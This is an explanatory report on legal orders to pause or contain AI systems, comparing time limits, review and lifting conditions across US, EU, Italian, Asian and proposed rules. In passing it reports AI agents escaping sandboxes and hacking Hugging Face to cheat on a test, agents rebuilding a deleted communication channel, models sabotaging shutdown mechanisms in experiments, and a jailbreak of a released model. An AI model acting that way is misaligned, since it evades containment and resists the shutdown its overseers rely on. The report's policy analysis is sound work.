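# Orders to pause or contain dangerous AI systems: time limits, review and renewal

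## What is a containment or pause order, and what limits can it carry?

A pause order is a binding legal order that temporarily stops the training, release or operation of a named artificial intelligence (AI) system. A containment order lets the system run under restrictions, such as an isolated environment or a closed list of users. Both raise questions that courts and health officers also face with detention and quarantine: how long the restriction may last, who must review it, and what the authority must prove to keep it in force.

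In July 2026, an incident at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, brought containment and pause orders before the US Congress. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with their usual safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models escaped their sandboxes (virtual computers isolated from the outside world) and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, largely to cheat on the test. Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part, two members of the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to limit or shut down such a system.

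### What there is to stop

An AI model of this kind is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine the model's output for any given input. To train the model, the developer runs it on enormous quantities of data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the output. The developer then tests the model and may deploy it, which means putting it to use or letting customers use it.

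An agent is a model joined to a program that lets it act. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, distinguishes these two parts, which people conflate in everyday talk. The model only produces output. When asked to send an email, it produces a request, and an ordinary program that holds the account password sends the email. Because that program is conventional software, conventional measures will stop it, such as revoking the password, closing the account or cutting the connection.

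An authority can intervene at any stage. It can forbid a developer to start or continue a training run, though the developer keeps any weights it has already saved. It can restrict testing or block the release of a finished model. After release, it can make the developer switch the model off for everyone, or only for certain users and uses. The choice of stage matters because an order against release would not have prevented the break-in in July. The break-in happened during a test, and the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to publish.

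Switching a model off leaves its weights intact. Thubron, in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill*, reports that OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model behind the incident, and that the bill would let officials order companies to preserve model weights. A halt is therefore more easily reversed than most restrictions on dangerous things, since the developer loses time and money but can load the same model again. This is a good argument for letting officials act early on thin evidence. But the danger also remains, because a model that could break into servers on the first day of a pause can still do so on the thirtieth unless someone has retrained it or repaired the systems around it.

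### Pause, containment, general pause and ban

OpenAI's handling of Astra, a later model, is an example of containment, although no authority ordered the company to act. In August 2026, Perez recounts, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls and moved Astra into isolated test environments with restricted access to networks and tools. Development continued, which a pause order would also have stopped.

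A general pause halts a whole class of AI development, whichever company or system is involved. Supporters might define the class by computing power and forbid every training run above a certain size. No single developer could end the pause by fixing its own model. A permanent ban has no end date and no condition for lifting it, and its most complete form is an order to delete the model's weights.

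The distinctions are less sharp than the definitions suggest. A pause order that an agency renews every month for ten years is effectively a ban. The "kill switch" in the bill's title is only the technical means of carrying out an order. A company can have an excellent kill switch even if the law doesn't specify who may order its use or how long the order may last.

### Why one order may stop only part of a system

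Perez identifies six places where someone can halt a running agent. Different parties usually control them, and something can survive a halt at any of them. "Deployer" here means the business that puts the agent to work.

| Site | What a halt there stops | What may carry on | Usual controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | New output | Instructions already issued | Model provider |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Access to a given tool | The program, by retrying or using another tool | Deployer |
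| The server running the agent's program | That copy of the program | A fresh copy started elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
| The servers running the model | The model's answers to requests | The program, with actions already under way | Model provider |
| The computing hardware | Access to processors | Work on processors already acquired, which export controls do not govern | Chip maker or regulator |
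| The power supply | The local equipment | Effects elsewhere; the logs may be lost | Utility or data centre |

A travel company might rent servers for a booking agent and pay another firm for the model inside it. An order to the travel company stops that agent, but the model remains available to every other customer, including those whose agents have the same flaw. An order to the model's provider covers all of these customers, but bookings already sent still go through. A halt at any of the six sites cannot reverse messages already sent, payments already made or records already changed. If the provider has published the model's weights, an order to the provider also does not cover copies that others have downloaded.

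The July incident supports this point. Early that month, OpenAI's security team rebuilt an internal software service that agents had overloaded, which wiped out a message board the agents had improvised there. By 8 July the agents had built another. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, puts the number of agents at about 1,200, all in separate sandboxes. Hugging Face later detected and stopped the intrusion into its own systems without knowing where it came from. But the agents were still running at OpenAI and kept attacking the company's internal networks until 19 July, when OpenAI began to stop the test runs. Perez counts the agents' shared channel as another site of interruption, which his list had missed.

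A capable system may also resist being halted. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. These contrived dilemmas show that the behaviour is possible, but not how common it is. In a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, the rate of resisting shutdown was about 16%. Perez still seems right to conclude that a stop must rest on controls the agent cannot alter, so an order would achieve little if a developer could comply by telling the model to stop.

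### Necessity, review and a bar on endless renewal

Critics of the bill worry more that the government will misuse its orders than that the orders will be too weak. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law to solve a cyber intrusion immediately, and thinks misuse is far more probable. His prediction can't be checked against experience, because Congress has never enacted a power of this kind. Someone who thinks misuse is less likely than he does could still want limits on the power, and three limits recur wherever the law restricts dangerous people or things.

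Necessity means that an order must serve a real protective need that no milder measure would meet. How much turns on this is plain from a test that OpenAI ran after the incident. When it placed its models in the ordinary ChatGPT set-up, with the standing instructions and software that customers get, their propensity to attack infrastructure during the hacking evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold. The figure is the company's own and concerns a single evaluation. If it holds up, an order that made the normal safeguards compulsory would remove most of the danger, and a total shutdown would need some further justification. (There might be one. A hundredth of a very large risk can still be too much.)

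An order also needs periodic review, because the need for it may end while it is still in force. A review is a scheduled check of whether the grounds for the order still hold. It takes place even if nobody complains, whereas an appeal has to be brought by the developer and is mostly about whether the order was right when the authority made it.

An order can be renewed indefinitely even if every review is honest. An official who keeps a safe system switched off costs a company money, but one who releases a dangerous system may have to explain a disaster, so officials are tempted to renew at every review. A renewal cap counters this by limiting how often, or for how long in total, an authority may renew an order. Perez wants every order to give reasons and to expire after a short period fixed by statute, unless the authority shows again that it is still necessary. The order would also state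 what must happen before the system can restart and who decides whether it has happened, and those affected could get a quick review. His proposal has no renewal cap, so an authority that could show necessity every time could keep a system off permanently.

### An end by date and an end by proof

An order can end in two ways. It can lapse, which means it ends automatically on a set date unless the authority renews it. It can also have a lifting condition, so that it ends once someone shows a stated fact, such as a verified repair.

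An order that expires on a set date puts the burden on the authority, which must gather evidence and act before that date to keep the system restricted. If an order has only a lifting condition, the system stays off until the developer proves that the condition has been met. Both rules can produce the wrong result. If an agency is slow or short of staff, an order can expire while the system is still dangerous. A lifting condition can keep a harmless system off for years because nobody knows how to demonstrate that it is harmless.

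OpenAI now expects staff to respond to its own most severe alerts by pausing the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This precaution causes little disruption when the halt lasts a few hours. If the same rule governed a halt of several months, a developer would have to prove that its model will never repeat the behavior, which is much harder than explaining one alarm.

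An order can carry both a date and a condition, and end at whichever comes first. Regulators could also put the time limit on permission to operate instead of on the order to stop. Perez describes proposals for processors that stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews their authorisation. If the regulator is responsible for renewal, it can halt the processors by doing nothing.

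### A 30-day order from beginning to end

Suppose a company called Tarn sells an agent that handles invoices (the company, agent and law are all invented). During an in-house test, the agent steals a password and enters a supplier's computer. On day 1, the regulator orders Tarn to stop all operation of the model for 30 days and to keep the weights. Before the order can be lifted, an outside laboratory must run the test 200 times on the repaired system without a break-out.

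On day 10, a review panel re-examines the order. The regulator can show that the agent is dangerous when it has access to tools, but has no evidence that the plain chat version is. The panel concludes that a milder measure is enough and changes the pause order to a containment order, which allows chat but keeps tool use off.

By day 28 the laboratory has finished its 200 runs and seen six break-outs, a rate of 3%. The panel accepts this as new evidence that the order is still necessary and renews it for days 31 to 60. The panel should have refused if the regulator had only resubmitted the original incident report.

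Tarn repairs the system a second time. By the end of day 60, the laboratory has completed 150 of the 200 new runs, all clean. The condition for lifting the order has not been met, but the law in this example permits only one renewal, so the order lapses and Tarn may switch the tools back on.

The 150 clean runs in a row don't prove that the system is safe, though the repair has very probably done something. If the system still broke out in 3% of runs, the chance of that record would be 0.97 to the power of 150, or about 1 in 100. But a system that broke out in 1% of runs would produce the same record more than one time in five. Without the cap, the regulator could have taken ten more days for testing, which would have been reasonable, but it could also have taken ten more months. The cap would mean little if the regulator could issue a new order on day 61 based on the old facts, so the law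 would have to require a new trigger, meaning a new event or finding that justifies an order.

### Who bears the restriction

The developer must obey the order and loses revenue and research time, but much of the harm falls on its users, who did nothing wrong and may have built their work around the system. An order can also cut off more users than the authority intended. In June 2026, a US directive barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and the company withdrew both from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. When a hospital or water utility depends on a halted system, the people it serves also lose out, though they may never have heard of the system. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

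An order that withdrew a model from everyone would also shut out people defending against attacks. According to Clubic's *Les États-Unis veulent pouvoir couper une IA jugée hors de contrôle*, Hugging Face could not get closed Western models to help analyse the July intrusion, because those models could not distinguish a legitimate investigator from an attacker. It instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, on its own machines. In that case the obstacle was the companies' own safeguards rather than a government order. However, an earlier halt at OpenAI would have spared Hugging Face the intrusion, and outsiders like it bear the risk whenever an order ends too soon.

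## How long have government suspensions of AI systems lasted?

The best-known government suspensions of AI systems have been short. The US directive against two Anthropic models in June 2026 lasted 18 days, and Italy's 2023 order against ChatGPT lasted about four weeks. Malaysia's block on the chatbot Grok in January 2026 lasted 12 days, and Indonesia's lasted 22. None had an end date when it began. Italy's January 2025 order against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek also had no end date, and it appears to still be in force after more than twenty months.

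### The US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. The company had tested Fable with the government before the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the launch, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

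Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding on to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

Officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unspecified national security threat. Anthropic received a written directive at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

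The directive was a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere, including inside the United States, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He did not tell the company to switch anything off. *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, quotes the requirement as running "until further notice".

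The order was written as a containment measure that let Americans go on using both models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it became a complete withdrawal because it took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The order also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the models. Rozenshtein (2026) warned in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such a control could shut out some of the researchers who would have to fix the problem. A few days' notice might have let Anthropic keep some American customers connected, though nobody has shown how quickly it could have built a nationality check.

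### What the government said, and what Anthropic answered

Accounts of Lutnick's stated reason for the restrictions differ, even among reporters who had seen the same letter. Reuters reported that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Bloomberg reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* helps explain the difference, reporting that Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence uses but did not explain which of those uses the models made possible.

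Anthropic understood the government's concern to be the jailbreak. Another possible reason for the order emerged later in the month. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), officials were concerned that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications provider. Soon after the shutdown, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out that the government had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. This lack of disclosure matters for the length of an order as much as for its fairness. Anthropic could fix a jailbreak, but a better filter would not address the choice of an unsuitable partner, and customers could not judge when either concern had ended.

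Anthropic objected mainly to the evidence. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as little more than asking Fable to read a body of code and fix the flaws. According to the statement, the demonstration found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass, and the government supplied only verbal evidence. Anthropic added that no developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, so a rule that recalled a model for one narrow bypass would stop nearly every new release in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent statutory process, but said the directive had not followed one.

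The government's side came largely from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, whose account Rozenshtein summarises. According to Sacks, the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, and the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model. He said the administration reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort after the company refused.

Anthropic has the stronger factual case on the public evidence. It later tested eight other models on the one flaw for which Fable had produced working attack code, and all eight, including the small Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it named the models, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position within two days of the order. The government has published nothing comparable. However, the tests cover only what Amazon's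 researchers got out of Fable, so they can't rule out that someone more determined could have got further with the same trick.

### From the closed list to the full return

Negotiations began almost immediately. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, with the National Cyber Director present, and were in contact with them nearly every day. A source told Reuters that Lutnick was holding regular calls with the company as he worked toward a deal. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a congressional letter of 18 June released by Representative Liccardo's office, called the directive a significant new use of export-control powers that raised questions for the whole industry.

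On 26 June, two weeks after the directive, Lutnick restored access to Mythos for more than 100 American companies and government agencies. His second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), named them in an annex. It also restored access for their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. This made the order an explicit containment order, with use limited to a closed list that Lutnick reserved the right to change at any time. Fable remained unavailable. The letter, quoted in Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, again kept the remaining requirements in place "until further notice".

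Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports from the letter that Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

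The return followed a technical change, the addition of a new classifier. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and the system passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. But it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, found both sets extraordinarily strong.

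If the government's testers also thought highly of the old safeguards, something besides the improved classifier probably contributed to the release. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes or assurances led officials to withdraw the controls. Lutnick publicly cited only an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models.

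### The delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI similarly delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without an order. On 26 June, the day the restrictions on Mythos were partly loosened, OpenAI released the model only to a short list of government-approved partners. Perez cites coverage of the public release on 9 July, about 13 days later, and traces the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements dating from August 2024.

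OpenAI complied, but it objected to this kind of access process becoming the long-term default because the process kept the best tools from developers, businesses and cyber defenders, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026).

An executive order from early June had created a voluntary framework under which developers could offer a model to the government for up to 30 days before giving it to trusted partners. The directive, which was mandatory, had no published time limit.

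### The legal basis for the June directive

Commerce had no dedicated power to halt AI systems, so it used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Act's implementing regulations allow the department to send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without the usual public consultation. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular Chinese customers, but a letter covering every foreign national was new. The department also relied on a provision for "interim controls" on emerging technology, but the Act does not specify how many days "interim" means.

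It is doubtful that the regulations covered the models. They apply to the release of technology to a foreign person, but a Fable customer receives only answers to questions sent over the internet, never the weights or source code. Harvard Law Review explains that the rules are a hard fit because the department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to its release, and has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The government could reply that rivals can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers to enormous numbers of questions. But the rules also exclude compiled software from this kind of control, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code.

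Congress seems to have seen the gap in export controls. In January 2026, Rozenshtein notes, the House passed a bill to extend the controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. There would have been little need for the bill if the controls already applied to such use.

One customer, the legal-technology company Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. The 2018 Act exempts decisions made under it from the general statute on judicial review of federal agencies, so a challenger has to use narrower arguments, such as that the department exceeded its powers or breached the Constitution. The scheme set no deadline for re-examining the directive.

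### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On 30 March 2023, the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. He gave as reasons that OpenAI did not tell people what it collected about them, had no evident legal basis for gathering personal data in bulk to train its models, sometimes generated false information about real people, and did not check users' ages although its terms excluded children under 13. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

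The president acted alone, under an urgency procedure in the Garante's internal regulations for when the board cannot meet in time. The board must ratify such a measure at its next meeting, within 30 days, or the measure loses its effect from the day he adopted it. Italian law therefore required an early check, but by the president's own colleagues, and no further deadline applied once they had ratified the order.

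On 11 April the board set out what OpenAI had to do, mostly by 30 April, for the suspension to end. The company had to publish a clear notice about its use of data. It had to give people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a way to object to that use and to have false information corrected or, where correction was impossible, deleted. It also had to choose a different legal basis for training and ask Italian users to confirm their age. Later deadlines applied to a public information campaign (15 May), a plan for proper age verification (31 May) and a working verification system (30 September).

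ChatGPT returned on 28 April, two days before the main deadline and five months before the last one. The Garante continued its investigation but let the service run while OpenAI finished the changes that took longer. Anyone could compare the Garante's list of required changes with what OpenAI had done, which was not possible for Fable.

A company's refusal to cooperate can leave a suspension without a negotiated list of conditions, as happened with DeepSeek. In January 2025 the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected and where they kept it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data, again with immediate effect and without an end date.

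DeepSeek's app was suspended for about ten weeks in South Korea, where the company cooperated, and indefinitely in Italy. In the middle of February 2025, DeepSeek accepted the South Korean privacy regulator's recommendation to suspend new downloads and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law. The app returned to the stores on 28 April. The comparison is rough because South Korea's measure was milder than Italy's and let existing users keep using the app.

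### The blocks on Grok

In early January 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok were turning photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Indonesia's communications ministry blocked access to Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia's communications regulator did the same the next day. The Malaysian regulator had already sent the company two notices that month. It considered the replies inadequate because they relied mainly on users to report abuse, and said the restriction would stay until effective safeguards were in place.

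Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, after X, the social network that carries Grok, introduced further safeguards. Indonesia restored access on 1 February based on a letter from X describing its measures, and warned that it would block Grok again if it found new violations. Neither government had published a test that the repaired system had to pass. "Effective safeguards" was a loose condition for lifting a block, and only the regulator could decide when X had met it.

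### The three-month limit in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits some urgent orders to three months. A company based mainly in one EU country normally answers to that country's data protection authority, which leads on cross-border cases and must consult the other national authorities. Article 66 lets another national authority bypass this procedure in exceptional circumstances, if people's rights need urgent protection. That authority's order then applies only in its own country and must specify how long it is valid. The authority must also send its reasons without delay to the other authorities concerned, the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board, on which the national authorities are represented.

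If the authority thinks that final measures are urgently needed, it can ask the Board for an urgent opinion or a binding decision. The Board has two weeks to adopt one, by simple majority. The article has no provision for the authority to extend its own measure.

Two cases from outside AI show both outcomes. In May 2021 the Hamburg authority banned Facebook for three months from using data from WhatsApp users in Germany, and asked the Board to order final measures. The Board found in July that Hamburg had not shown the urgency needed for them. From 4 August 2023 Norway, which applies the GDPR without being an EU member, banned behavioural advertising by Meta, Facebook's parent company, for three months. On 27 October, a week before the ban would have expired, the Board decided that the Irish authority must impose a final ban across the European Economic Area.

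Article 66's three-month limit did not apply to either Italian order. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU in the spring of 2023, and DeepSeek had none in January 2025, so there was no lead authority to bypass. The Garante could act under Article 58, which allows a "temporary or definitive" limitation on processing and sets no maximum length for either. OpenAI has since moved responsibility for its European users to an Irish company. To act alone against ChatGPT today, the Garante would normally have to use Article 66, and its order would end after three months unless the Board agreed to something more permanent. A company with no EU base does not get this protection, which is odd because where a company is based has little to do with how long its product stays dangerous.

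### Did law or bargaining decide the length?

| Case | Legal basis | Stated end date | Reviewer | Lifting condition | Actual length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US, 2026 | Export Control Reform Act; "is informed" letter | None; "until further notice" | None scheduled; a customer sued | None published | 18 days; 14 for approved users of Mythos |
| GPT-5.6, US, 2026 | None; a request under voluntary agreements | None published | None | None published | About 13 days |
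| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | GDPR Article 58; the Garante's urgency procedure | None | The Garante's board, within 30 days; courts on appeal | Published list | 29 days |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | GDPR Article 58 | None | Courts on appeal | No agreed list | Apparently still in force |
| Grok, Indonesia, 2026 | Rules on private online services | None | No scheduled outside review | Measures acceptable to the ministry | 22 days |
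| Grok, Malaysia, 2026 | Communications law | None | No scheduled outside review | "Effective safeguards" | 12 days |

None of these orders ended on a date set by a statute or a judge, so the law did not fix how long they lasted. The closest case is Italy's date of 30 April, but that was a deadline for OpenAI, and missing it would have made the suspension longer.

Bargaining explains the American cases well. Two of Anthropic's commitments, on protocols for future models and on reporting malicious activity, were unrelated to repairing the bypass that Amazon had found. GPT-5.6 was delayed for a similar length of time without a legal order. Officials complained about Anthropic's attitude as well as its product, telling Axios in *They screwed us* (2026) that the company had failed to honour the recent executive order on cybersecurity and had not taken the matter seriously.

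Both sides had reasons to settle. Anthropic had filed for a stock market listing after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, and Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the listing. The government risked weakening confidence in American AI if it kept a leading model offline for long.

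A more innocent explanation is that the suspensions were short because the repairs were quick. Anthropic trained a new classifier, OpenAI added an age check and X restricted Grok. Mythos, the less guarded of the two American models, returned first but only for a vetted list of users, which also fits the government's stated fear of diversion. Quick repairs explain Italy's 2023 suspension at least as well as bargaining does, because the Garante published its demands and they matched its complaints. In the American case, the commitments about future models are hard to explain as repairs.

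The law may still have had an indirect influence. A government has more reason to settle before a court rules if its legal basis is doubtful, and the restrictions were first loosened three days after the customer sued. But the timing alone is weak evidence, because the talks were already well advanced.

The companies could not plan around any of this. On 3 August, five senators complained in a letter that Commerce and Anthropic had negotiated the resolution out of public view (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They gave the administration 30 days to set out its criteria for imposing, narrowing and lifting restrictions, its timelines for decisions, and any route to reconsideration or appeal. They also argued that customers who cannot predict a shutdown will turn to Chinese models, and pointed out that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension.

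## What do AI laws and bills say about how long a halt lasts?

Laws written for AI are almost as vague about the length of a halt as the export rules behind the June directive. Nearly all of their deadlines cover how fast a company must stop or repair a system, not when it may switch the system back on. The best-known American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, sets no end date for an order, no scheduled review and no condition for lifting it. California's recommendations of November 2026 are better on this point because they would require officials to rescind an order once the imminent danger had passed, but they are not yet law.

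### Seven binding rules among forty

In an October 2026 study, Perez examined forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, treaties, technical standards and company safety policies. Seven contain a binding rule on stopping an AI system or service, or on building in the means to stop it. They are the EU's AI Act, two Korean statutes, Vietnam's AI law, two sets of Chinese rules and a California law on labelling AI-generated content. None of the seven fully specifies when operation may resume. The survey does not cover every country, and it leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving.

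California's labelling law sets a typical deadline. A developer must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered the licensed system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated. The customer must then stop using the system. The law has no procedure for reinstating the licence if the customer restores the marking.

A voluntary policy can be more specific about when a halt ends. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, commits it to halt development of a model that reaches the Critical level until the company has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. OpenAI wrote this condition, decides when it has been met and can change it.

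### The EU AI Act

The AI Act gives most of its powers to stop AI systems to national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that check whether products on sale are safe and lawful. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a risky system in breach of the Act must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the operator does too little by then, the authority must take "provisional measures", such as banning the system from the national market. It can also recall the system, which may mean disabling copies that customers already use.

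The 15 working days limit how long the operator can delay. The provisional measures that follow have no expiry date, but the other national authorities and the European Commission can object to them. The text that the EU adopted in 2024 normally gives them three months to do so. If anyone objects, the Commission must decide within six months of the original notification whether the measure was justified, and the country must withdraw it if it was not. If nobody objects, the law treats the measure as justified.

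An urgent order under the GDPR ends after three months if the European Data Protection Board has not acted, whereas an order under the AI Act is confirmed if no one objects within three months. The AI Act's check covers whether the authority was right to act, but neither Article 79 nor Article 81, which governs the Commission's decision, schedules a later check of whether the system is still dangerous.

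Article 82 comes closer to setting a condition for lifting a restriction. It covers high-risk systems, meaning those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. The authority must require the operator to take all appropriate measures so that the system no longer presents the risk. An operator who has removed the risk has a good argument for ending the restriction, though the article does not specify a test. Article 83 is simpler because it deals with faults the operator can fix, such as missing documents or safety marks.

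Article 93 lets the Commission itself request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, the kind that developers build chatbots and agents on. The article sets no maximum period for the restriction. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Perez, Article 93 is the only binding provision in his survey that applies to the underlying model.

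The Act also requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar, but only the people the deployer assigns to oversee the system may use it. If the deployer has reason to think that even correct use of the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and then inform the provider or distributor and the authority. The Act does not specify when the deployer may resume use.

### Korea, Vietnam and China

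Korea has had an emergency shutdown power since 2020, in its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. The head of any central government agency can request a shutdown from a developer, provider or user if this is necessary to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. Because the power covers only imminent harm, a company could argue that a request is no longer valid once the danger ends. But the provision has no time limit and no procedure for settling that argument. Perez doubts that the power could work in a real emergency, since it is spread across the central government and no dedicated institution runs it.

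Korea's newer AI statute, in force since January 2026, ties the length of a halt to compliance. After an investigation, the Minister of Science and ICT can order a company to stop or correct a breach of its safety duties. A company that offered high-impact AI without assigning anyone to oversee it could have to withdraw the service until it did. The company would know what it had to do to resume the service, but the system could still be dangerous after the company appointed an overseer.

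Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence has applied since March 2026, and Perez considers it the national law that most completely sets out who is responsible for stopping an AI system. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, temporarily suspend or recall the system. Government agencies can require temporary suspension, recall or reassessment "when necessary". The law doesn't limit how long a temporary suspension can last. It lists reassessment as an alternative to suspension and doesn't require it after one.

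A transitional rule in the same law lets older systems keep running for 12 months while their operators adapt, or 18 months in healthcare, education and finance. The authority can request that such a system be suspended or permanently shut down if it determines that the system poses a risk of serious harm, even if no incident has occurred.

China's rules use suspension mainly to enforce other duties. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, regulators can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the circumstances are serious. Under the 2026 measures on human-like AI services, which took effect in July, regulators can start by warning the provider, criticizing it publicly or ordering it to correct the problem within a set period, and they can suspend new registrations. If the provider refuses to correct the problem, or the case is serious, they can order it to stop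 the service and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The fine can reach 200,000 yuan if people's lives or health have been harmed.

The "set period" is again a deadline for the provider. A provider that makes the corrections can presumably expect to return, but the article sets no date by which regulators must let it back. Providers that discover a major security threat must also limit or stop the service themselves and store the relevant records. Those records would help anyone who later had to decide whether a restart was safe.

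### American rules and two failed bills

No AI statute in the United States gives officials a comparable power. President Trump's Executive Order 14,409, which created the voluntary 30-day access framework, does not let officials halt a system. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval.

California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report serious safety incidents, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law authorizes the agency that receives the report to halt the system.

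California's legislature had gone further in 2024 with S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down a model's training, the model itself and every derivative under their control, and to describe in advance the conditions for a shutdown. These provisions concerned the start of a shutdown, and the developer rather than an official would have written the conditions.

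The PAUSE Act of 2026, a narrower California bill that failed, had a clear rule for ending a halt. It covered companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and emotional support. If a user showed credible signs of crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange and decided what to do. This rule was easy to write because a person can read one conversation in minutes. Finding out whether a model can still break into servers takes much longer, and experts may disagree about the answer.

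### The AI Kill Switch Act, day by day

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would cover an AI system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The company would also have to offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Such companies would have to keep the ability to stop the model from answering requests, cut off users and shut the system down.

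The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, a system hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring, and unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself and that officials would get no direct access to its servers.

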